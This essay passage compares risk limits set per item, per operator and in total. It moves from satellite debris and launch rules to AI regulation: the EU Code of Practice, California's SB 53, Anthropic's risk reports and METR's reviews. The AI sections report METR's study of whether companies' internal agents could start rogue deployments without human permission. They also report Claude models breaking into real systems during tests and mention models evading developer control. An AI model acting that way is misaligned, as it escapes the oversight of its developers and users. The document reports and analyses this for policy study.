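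More than 85% of the forecast risk comes from SpaceX's Starlink. In a letter of 9 October 2023, SpaceX called the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. It also demanded a retraction, according to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*. SpaceX argued that its satellites are designed to burn up completely, that the study relied on 23-year-old data from Iridium satellites, which were not designed to do so, and that nobody had reported debris from the 358 Starlink satellites it had scrapped.

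The argument about design matters most, and the FAA had already allowed for it. In its report, the FAA concluded that the increase in risk would be minimal if SpaceX is right that no debris survives, and recommended a definitive test. The lack of reported debris is weaker evidence. At three fragments per satellite, 358 satellites would have dropped about 1,000 fragments, most of them into the sea, and someone who finds one on land may not know what it is. The lack of casualties is weaker still, because the forecast implies only about 0.02 casualties from 358 re-entries.

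Even if the forecast of 0.6 casualties a year is right, the risk to each of the 8 billion people on Earth is about 1 in 13 billion a year. Anyone who wants to limit the total has to argue that the number of people hurt matters in itself, however small the risk to each person.

The 0.6 covers only people on the ground. The FAA also estimates a chance of 0.0007 a year by 2035 that a fragment brings down an aircraft. If such a crash killed 150 people, it would add about 0.1 expected deaths a year, and it would be by far the largest accident on an F-N graph. HSE's limit for one chemical site allows accidents with 50 or more deaths 0.0002 times a year, so the constellations' combined risk would be 3.5 times that limit. A limit for one site is the wrong test for all the world's air traffic, but no satellite limit provides a better one, because the FCC limit covers casualties from one spacecraft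 at a time.

### Who could limit the total

In 2019 the US government revised its debris guidelines to recommend that large constellations limit their cumulative casualty risk. The recommendation applies to government systems, not companies. The FAA concluded that it would need a new regulation to cover the combined risk of commercial constellations, and that it would not write one if the FCC or the Department of Commerce began to regulate that risk. The FAA also lacks authority over foreign companies that launch from other countries, and an operator can launch part of a constellation abroad. OneWeb, for example, used Russian Soyuz rockets.

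The FCC has approved Starlink's second generation in stages, licensing 7,500 of the 30,000 satellites in 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026. If each satellite lasts five years, 15,000 satellites mean 3,000 re-entries a year, for which the limit per spacecraft allows a total of 0.3 expected casualties. Licensing in stages lets the FCC review experience before it approves more, which may be useful if debris turns out to survive re-entry, but it does not cap the fleet's total risk.

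In 2023 the FAA also proposed a rule that would strictly limit uncontrolled re-entries of upper stages, the parts of rockets that carry satellites into their final orbits. An operator could instead steer the stage to a controlled re-entry, move it to a less crowded orbit, send it away from Earth or retrieve it within five years. This would lower the total risk by removing the most dangerous objects. One upper stage that launched 60 Starlink satellites weighed more than 25 tons, compared with about 17 tons for all 60 satellites.

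A limit for each constellation could give SpaceX three allowances, because The Aerospace Corporation lists the company's satellites as three constellations. A limit for each operator would avoid that. If it were 10⁻² expected casualties a year, SpaceX's 8,386 re-entries would have to average about 10⁻⁶ each, a hundredth of the present limit. A satellite that burns up completely would meet this easily. If some debris survives, the company would probably have to steer its satellites into empty ocean.

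Scaling the allowance to revenue, as is done for ships, would work badly for satellites. At the benchmark of 0.73 deaths per $1 billion, a constellation with revenue of $10 billion would be allowed about seven deaths a year, more than ten times the casualties that the FAA forecasts for all 12 constellations. The maritime benchmarks come from workers, who are paid, and passengers, who choose to travel, whereas falling debris can hit someone who has never used a satellite service. DNV likewise excludes people ashore from its method and leaves their protection to national authorities.

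### One launch limit for three hazards

The FAA has already merged several launch risk limits into one, though the merged limit covers the combined hazards of a single launch, not the combined risk of several launches. Its earlier rules set a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gases and the blast wave from an explosion. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ (100 × 10⁻⁶) for all three together. The table shows how the change affects four hypothetical launches, in millionths of an expected casualty.

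| Launch | Debris | Toxic gases | Blast | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | passes | passes |
| B | 80 | 5 | 5 | 90 | fails | passes |
| C | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | fails | passes |
| D | 45 | 35 | 30 | 110 | fails | fails |

The old rules rejected launch C but allowed launch A, which is more than twice as dangerous. People near a launch site have no reason to care which hazard might injure them, so the single limit reflects their risk better. It is also more lenient, since every launch that met the old limits also meets the new one. The highest allowed total rises only from 90 to 100, but the allowed risk from debris alone more than triples.

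Merging was simple because the limits concern expected casualties. Expected casualties from the three hazards add even when one explosion causes all three, provided that the analyst doesn't count the same victim twice. With an F-N line, the FAA would also have needed to know how often the hazards occur together, a problem nuclear engineers also face when one site has several reactors.

The unit is still a single launch. A launch that carries 60 satellites is allowed up to 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, and the satellites are allowed 60 times as many when they re-enter years later. The Aerospace Corporation estimates that maintaining the proposed constellations would take about 120 launches a year. If every launch reached its limit, they would cause 0.012 expected casualties a year, about an eightieth of what the FCC limit allows for the satellites.

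## AI: a limit for each model

An AI model is a trained program, stored as a file of numbers called weights. A developer typically trains it once, then sells access or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most proposals to limit AI risk apply to one model at a time, because someone can approve or refuse each release.

By 2024 a few leading developers had set capability thresholds for their models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would add safeguards. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out when severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed stating such limits directly, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, a new model might be allowed to raise the chance that cybercrime causes a given amount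 of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

They applied these thresholds to decisions such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, because they thought much of the risk could come from a small number of such decisions. They also considered AI risk estimates unreliable. They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set their capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

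### What a threshold has to cover

Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller part of the total risk. Chemical companies divide a site's limit among its possible accidents for the same reason.

A limit for an AI model may have to count harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any country. American nuclear goals count only people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. The number of people within reach limits the worst accident at a chemical plant, but an AI model's F-N curve has no such natural limit.

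Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a convenient period, but add that developing a biological weapon may take several years, in which case the harm would fall outside that period. The total risk allowed also depends on whether the limit applies to each release or to each year in service. If a developer replaces its model every three months, a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each year in service allows the year's four models a combined risk of 4 × 0.25 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴, while a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each release allows them 4 × 10⁻⁴.

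Their list of things to settle omits the number of models. Suppose a regulator allowed each model to cause events that kill ten or more people at a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year. Six models in service all year could then cause 6 × 10⁻⁴ such events a year, or about one every 1,700 years, and the developer could raise the total by releasing a seventh.

Since 2024 more developers have published safety frameworks, and the EU, California and New York have introduced legal duties for the largest of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, finds that thresholds still rest largely on capabilities or on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". It also describes new methods for quantifying risk. One estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do, first without AI and then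 with it.

These estimates cover only some of the possible scenarios, so workshop participants warned that they may be lower bounds. A model with an estimated risk of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year appears to meet the limit of 10⁻⁴. But if the analysts' scenarios account for only half the risk, the true figure is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the model fails. Koessler and colleagues' rule implies that an estimate covering half the risk should meet half the limit.

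### The unit in the EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives developers one way to comply. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

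The Code applies to models, but it uses the word "model" in two ways. When a company assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. When the company compares one model with another, "model" means a single version. The Code does not apply to AI systems, products that combine a model with other software, but a company still has to take into account the systems it can reasonably foresee.

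The company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to set its criteria in advance, so it can't simply loosen them when a release is due, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The criteria are usually tiers of capability, and the company has to justify why they keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Every company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

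The overall judgement should stop a company from passing a model whose four risks are each tolerable but too high together. However, it covers only one model. A company may also express its estimates in words such as "moderate", and nobody can add up six moderate risks and compare the sum with a limit. British chemical companies also choose internal targets, but HSE's limit for a site applies regardless. The Code contains no such external figure.

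### Versions, old models and copies

Developers keep changing a model after its release, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that further work by the original developer on the same large training run never creates a new model. If the six models in the example are versions from two training runs, they count as two, and the total allowance falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

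Applying one limit to all versions from the same training run makes it harder for a developer to pass by splitting a model into versions. Suppose one training run leads to a general version with a frequency of 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a coding version with 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ and a version for scientists with 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. Each is below the limit of 10⁻⁴, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ exceeds it. A developer can still get another allowance of 10⁻⁴ by starting a new training run.

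The Code treats comparisons between models more loosely. If a model scores no higher than an approved reference model on certain tests, and the company sees no other reason to expect more risk, the company can skip some duties, such as outside evaluation. Ten models could each qualify against the same reference model, and the comparison does not account for how many there are.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, another company could add 3 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Two companies could also each add a quarter of the original compute, one after the other, without either becoming a provider.

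The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly changed what downloaded models could do by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and the Commission still expects to judge individual cases. Under a limit for each model, it would also have to decide whether a modified version uses up the original developer's allowance or gets a new one.

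Developers often keep old models in service after releasing a successor. A developer that releases a model every six months and keeps each for three years has six in service at any time. If it retired each after one year, it would have two, and a limit for each model would allow it a third as much total risk. Under the Code, a company must monitor each model until retirement, but it must update the risk report at least every six months only for its most capable models.

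Whether the risks of six models add up depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one group a year tries to build a weapon with an AI model's help, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding whichever model it uses. The total risk is then 10⁻⁴ a year whether the developer has one model in service or six. An analyst who assesses each model as if the group would choose that one gets 10⁻⁴ six times, and the sum of 6 × 10⁻⁴ counts the same group six times. But if the models control equipment in different factories, their accident risks do add up, because each model can fail independently of the others.

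Models with published weights are the hardest to count. Anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't retire the model. A developer that publishes one such model a year has ten in circulation after ten years, with a total allowance of 10⁻³ a year. Under the Code, a company should restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risk becomes unacceptable, but a recall does not reach copies on other people's computers. Developers of open models with systemic risk have the same legal duties as developers of closed ones, so the assessment before publication matters most.

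Copies on a developer's own servers are simpler, because they all belong to one model. A fixed limit for that model becomes stricter for each task as use grows. A limit of 10⁻⁴ a year allows one disaster in 10¹³ tasks if the model does a billion tasks a year, and one in 10¹⁴ if it does ten billion. Britain's fixed allowance is similarly stricter for a long pipeline. A developer could double its total allowance by training a second model and sending half the tasks to it, just as a pipeline operator could by declaring one pipeline to be two.

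### The model or the system

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which can act through tools such as a web browser or access to a company's computers. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider AI systems rather than models alone, since most efforts to model risk would include the tools, the interface and the software that directs the model. They state this choice of scope without arguing for it at length, but their account of risk supports it, because they treat a model's capabilities as a source of risk that leads to harm only through people, targets and defences.

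Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what an advanced system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools it has and what other software it works with. They list defining a system's scope as an unsolved problem.

A model's risk can depend heavily on the system it is used in. Suppose a model that only answers questions would cause a disaster 10⁻⁶ times a year, but the same model with access to a water company's controls would cause one 2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. Under a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year, the model would pass if assessed alone, but the system with access to the controls would fail. However, if the limit applied to each system, 1,000 companies could each build one from the same model, and together they would be allowed 0.1 disasters a year, or one every ten years. A fault in the model could also affect many of the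 systems at once.

It therefore makes sense to estimate the risk of each system but add up the results for each model. The company that builds a system can remove a dangerous tool, but only the model's developer can retrain the model for everyone. The Code partly does this by requiring developers to test a model with the kinds of tools they expect it to have, and to update their risk report if the way others build on it changes materially. To calculate a total, developers would need much better information from the companies that build on their models.

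An allowance for one system can also be divided among its parts. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that monitors a working AI system and adjusts it when its estimated risk grows. They define risk as the expected amount of harm over a period, and split the system's total budget B into three:

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(model)

Suppose the budget is 10 units of harm a year, with 3 for data, 2 for hardware and 5 for the model, and the estimated harms are 4, 1 and 3. The total of 8 is within the budget, but the data exceeds its share of 3, so the software has to act, for example by restricting which datasets the system uses. A regulator that divides a national limit among plants can be overcautious in the same way.

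Dividing a system is harder than dividing a site, however. A storage tank can explode by itself, but data, hardware and a model cause harm only in combination. Banerjee and Raju call their split operational, and do not claim that the parts cause harm independently or that anyone can tell from the system's behaviour alone which part is responsible. Their basic version leaves out external tools and human oversight, though they allow for adding them. For an agent with access to a water company's controls, tools and oversight could easily be the largest part of the risk.

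### What counts as one event

An F-N curve requires a death toll for each event. An explosion happens at one place and time, but an attack with AI can last for weeks. Suppose a group uses a model to attack 30 hospitals, ten a week for three weeks, and two patients die at each.

| What counts as one event | Number of events | Deaths in each | Events with ten or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
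| The attack on one hospital | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| One week of attacks | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| The whole campaign | 1 | 60 | 1 |

Counting each hospital separately would leave all 60 deaths outside a limit that starts at ten deaths. The whole campaign is the better unit because one group planned it, and stopping that group early would have prevented the later attacks.

Many small harms are harder to count. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice, and each year 200 people die in separate cases after following it who would otherwise have lived. (Koessler and colleagues suggest this "but for" test from law as the minimum for blaming a model.) If each death counts as an event, no event reaches ten deaths, and the model meets the limit of 10⁻⁴. If the whole year counts as one event, an event with 200 deaths happens every year, 10,000 times the permitted frequency.

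Counting a year's deaths as one event seems wrong if they come from 200 unrelated mistakes, just as nobody counts a year of road deaths as one crash. But if a faulty update makes a model give the same bad advice in thousands of conversations, and 40 people die before the developer corrects it, the deaths have one cause and one remedy. It would be reasonable to count them as one event, lasting from the faulty version's release until the developer fixes or withdraws it.

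The records the Code requires would help with this. A company has to report the start and end dates of a serious incident, the chain of events that led to it and an analysis of its root cause. It may put similar incidents in one report if they happen close enough together, but that rule covers only reporting and doesn't settle how many events an F-N curve should contain.

A regulator could instead group deaths by time, but would have to avoid splitting one event between two periods. If a fault kills eight people in the last week of March and eight in the first week of April, neither month reaches ten deaths. A moving 30-day window would count all 16 together, much as Dutch pipeline analysts centre a kilometre-long section on every point of the pipe.

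Two measures from other industries need no definition of an event. The first is expected deaths, which are 200 a year however the cases are grouped. The second is the Dutch formula for a national ceiling, which adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths in a year. If the 200 deaths are independent, the standard deviation is about 14 and the formula gives about 242. A model with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 20,000 people also has 200 expected deaths, but its standard deviation is about 1,990 and the formula gives about 6,170. A yearly measure like this would suit AI models better than an F-N line because it includes deaths that happen one at a time and still gives more weight to a possible catastrophe.

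## AI: a limit for each developer

A limit for each model gives a developer a new allowance every time it trains another model. If the limit applies to the developer, a company with six models has to keep their combined risk within one allowance. No government appears to have set a numerical limit for each developer. Researchers have proposed one, a few assessments cover whole companies but give their conclusions in words, and California has placed legal duties on developers.

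### A budget of risk

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, treat the limit as a budget. The developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity of harm per year. It may then take on risk up to that amount as it develops models, and decides how to divide the allowance among capabilities. A company that wants its models to be good at coding could give a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks.

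Two thresholds turn the budget into a working rule. One is for a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and the other is for the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches that score. In their fictional illustration, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a certain level of security against theft. The aim is to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million of economic damage below 1% a year. (They print "below $500M", which must be a slip, since it would limit small losses and leave large ones unlimited.)

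Any two of the tolerance, the test score and the safeguards determine the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scoring 60% on the test would have a 4% chance a year of causing such damage without safeguards. Safeguards that prevent three-quarters of the risk bring it down to 1%. If the 1% tolerance covers the whole company, and the company has two such models whose risks are separate, each model gets 0.5% and its safeguards have to prevent seven-eighths of the risk. If the company can't achieve that, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development.

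The illustration's limit of 1% a year for a $500 million loss would be lenient for a chemical plant. At the $7 million per life saved that Spouge and Skjong use for ships, $500 million equals about 71 deaths. HSE's line for one site, 0.01/N, allows accidents with 71 or more deaths 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, about 1/71 of the illustration's limit. The illustration's figures are only meant to explain the method, but a real developer would have to defend a number like this.

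Campos and colleagues don't settle what the risk budget covers. They define risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, which would include every developer, but then describe the budget as something each developer uses up. In their illustration, the thresholds apply to "a model", and the company's risk register, its central record of risks, needs to list only the level for its riskiest model. If a company has five models, each with a separate 0.3% chance a year of causing the damage, the register shows 0.3% and the company seems to be well within its 1% limit, although the total is 1.5%. To keep its total risk within a budget, a company has to record the sum for all its models.

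A budget also needs a common unit. Campos and colleagues suggest thresholds in money for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological risks. A developer can't move allowance from one to the other without deciding how much money to treat as equivalent to one death. If it keeps separate budgets to avoid that decision, it can't shift allowance between them to where the benefits are greatest.

They argue that regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by allowing less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But that limit is per flight hour, so the number of accidents it permits rises with traffic, whereas a developer's risk budget would stay fixed.

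### Assessments of whole companies

According to Campos and colleagues, no developer had stated its risk tolerance in this form as of early 2025. Company-wide assessments since then have described risk in words instead of numbers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR describes the exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, whatever the companies release.

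Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR also drew on its own tests and public research. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

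That verdict covers four companies together. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers of the summary can't tell whether one was much worse than the rest. Any company could also leave the pilot silently before it approved the use of its information, so nobody outside would know if a fifth had joined and then left because it disliked its results. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the process, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant.

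Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the company's own "activities as a whole", including models that only its staff use. Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months. The first report rated four threats.

| Threat | Models at the centre of the analysis | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
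| Automated research speeds up dangerously | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Someone makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| Someone makes a new type of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model. The table also includes Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only the company's lighter safeguards. A weaker model with lighter safeguards can be the more dangerous of the two, and an assessment of only the newest release would leave it out.

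Like the verbal ratings that the EU's Code allows, these four can't be added up. If "very low" meant 10⁻⁵ a year and "low" meant 10⁻⁴, the total would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If they meant 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which the words also allow, it would be a hundred times as high. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and uses separate documents to address the lower thresholds in laws like California's. An attack that killed 200 people might therefore fall outside the ratings.

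The next rating change shows how hard the words are to interpret. During 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems in what were meant to be simulated cybersecurity tests. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents, so the models may have been no more dangerous than before.

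Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models. One of them, Model 2, is for internal use only and is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5. An assessment tied to public releases would have left out the company's strongest model.

METR has checked several parts of these reports, with varying access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

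Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because the safeguards or training were good. They thought the report's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating based on limited abilities may be out of date when the next model arrives, whereas good safeguards could protect against several generations of models.

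METR had much better access for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

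Anthropic's August risk report comes close to defining a company total. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, the company's report treats the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz agrees with the definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate or use the sum. He also objects that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Any company total is limited by the list of risks it covers, and Anthropic wrote this list itself.

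### California's SB 53

California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025. In the official text, reproduced in State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion of property damage. Either has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

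- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first outcome counts injuries as well as deaths, although an analysis by the California Legislature shortens it to "more than 50 deaths". An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would qualify. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

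HSE's 2001 limit for a chemical site uses almost the same death toll, 50 or more, but also sets a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, which SB 53 does not. According to the legislature's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain how they manage the risk. Its list of three acts is also narrower than HSE's limit, which covers accidents of any cause. If an AI agent opened the wrong valve at a factory by mistake and killed 60 people, the accident might not count under SB 53, because a mistake is not murder or assault and the agent had not evaded anyone's control.

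The law places its duties on developers, but each duty has its own unit.

| Duty | Who has it | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | The company |
| Publish a transparency report before or at release | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | The company |
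| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | Each incident |

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a developer can't escape the heavier duties by splitting itself into subsidiaries. It doesn't add up compute across models, so a company that trained ten models with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations each would not be a frontier developer.

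The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier model", so a developer could reasonably judge each model's risk too small to be material and never add the risks up. The state couldn't easily add them up either, because developers may describe their risks in words rather than numbers.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also puts its duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June counted harm to 100 or more people and would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. That ban would have set a limit for each model, though in words and not as a number. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

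Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill in Congress in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal from that year, and as stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubts that the draft was clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). This test would have applied to each model separately, so a company could have kept all its models if none of them met it individually.

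### Regulating the company or the model

Developers' own policies already apply to both models and companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, which apply to models. The policies also include measures that mostly apply to the company. Eleven include security against the theft of model weights, and all twelve include some form of accountability, such as board oversight.

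The case for regulating the company is clearest when a model is used only internally. A model like Model 2 is never released, so a rule that applies at release doesn't cover it. It may still write code, run experiments and help to train the next model, and any fault it introduces could affect every later model. Campos and colleagues add that a developer could lose control of a model during training, before a regulator could approve or refuse its release.

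Weight security also belongs to the company. Suppose a developer stores five models on the same servers, and the chance of a break-in is 1% a year. A thief who broke in would get all five models. If each model were assessed separately, each would have a 1% chance of theft, and adding these together would wrongly suggest a 5% chance of a break-in. Better security protects all five models, so its value is easy to underestimate if it is assessed only on the benefit to one model at a time, as with the coating on Dutch LPG tankers.

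The safety culture argument here is similar to the one about BP's refineries. Campos and colleagues warn that when staff have incentives to report good news, senior managers may hear only a small part of what they need to know about risk. A developer with that problem would underestimate its total risk, as BP could have, so an inspector is more likely to find the problem by talking to staff than by checking that total against a numerical limit.

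However, a verdict on a whole company can hide one dangerous model. Suppose nine models each have a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year and a tenth has 9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, just within a company limit of 10⁻⁴. If the company publishes only the word "low" and not a figure for each model, outsiders can't see that withdrawing the tenth would remove 91% of the risk. This is a reason to publish the parts along with the total, as the IAEA advises for nuclear sites, not a reason to abandon the total.

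Timing is a more serious objection. A regulator can require tests before a release, whereas a periodic report describes a company as it was weeks or months earlier. A developer that releases a model every three months could have the next one in use before outsiders finish assessing the last. The remedy is also clearer for a model. A regulator can stop its release, but if a whole company is too risky, the regulator has to decide which of the company's activities to restrict.

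Rules for companies can miss small developers too. A firm with $400 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as any other, but SB 53 would not require it to publish a framework or assess the risks of internal use. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and left them to later laws. A capability threshold for each model would cover such companies now. If a developer licensed its riskiest model to an independent firm, its total risk would fall, as an oil company's does when it sells a plant.

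A regulator could avoid most of these problems by using both units, with a test for each model before release and a company-wide limit that includes internal use and theft. SB 53 has this structure, but it requires disclosure and sets no limit, so its effect depends on what companies put in their frameworks. Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable while nobody can estimate these risks well, but it also lets a company fully comply with its own framework while its total risk keeps rising.

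## AI: a limit for all developers together

A limit for each developer gives every new company its own allowance, so total risk can keep rising even if every company complies. Total AI risk is the risk from all developers' models together, including harm that arises when the models interact. No government or company appears to have set a numerical limit on it. Developers more often assess marginal risk, the risk that one more model or developer adds to a chosen baseline.

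If the chance of some disaster is 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year without a new model and 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ with it, the model's marginal risk is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. An assessor who reports only that figure leaves out the existing risk, which is 25 times as large.

Companies have a good reason to use marginal risk anyway. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well, whereas a comparison can be informative even when both sides of it are uncertain. The result depends on the baseline, however, so the same model may look dangerous on one comparison and harmless on another. An assessor can compare a new model with what people can do unaided, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

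### Competitors' models as the baseline

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | How other developers' models could affect its decisions (frameworks in force in October 2025) |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
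| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers the capability a model adds to available tools, including models with published weights |
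| Amazon | It considers the help a model gives beyond existing tools, which might include other models |

Oddly, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical under Meta's definition, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already gone ahead without safeguards, the extra risk from lowering its own would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk in that case and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI argued that a careless competitor would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It would change them only if it rigorously confirmed the facts, judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announced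 the change and stayed more protective than the competitor.

The reasoning is plausible. If anyone can use an equally capable model with no safeguards, expensive safeguards on a second model may not stop a single attack, and they put the careful company at a disadvantage. But other industries rarely accept this argument. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators use the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The AI clauses instead let a company compare itself with the least careful developer of a similar model.

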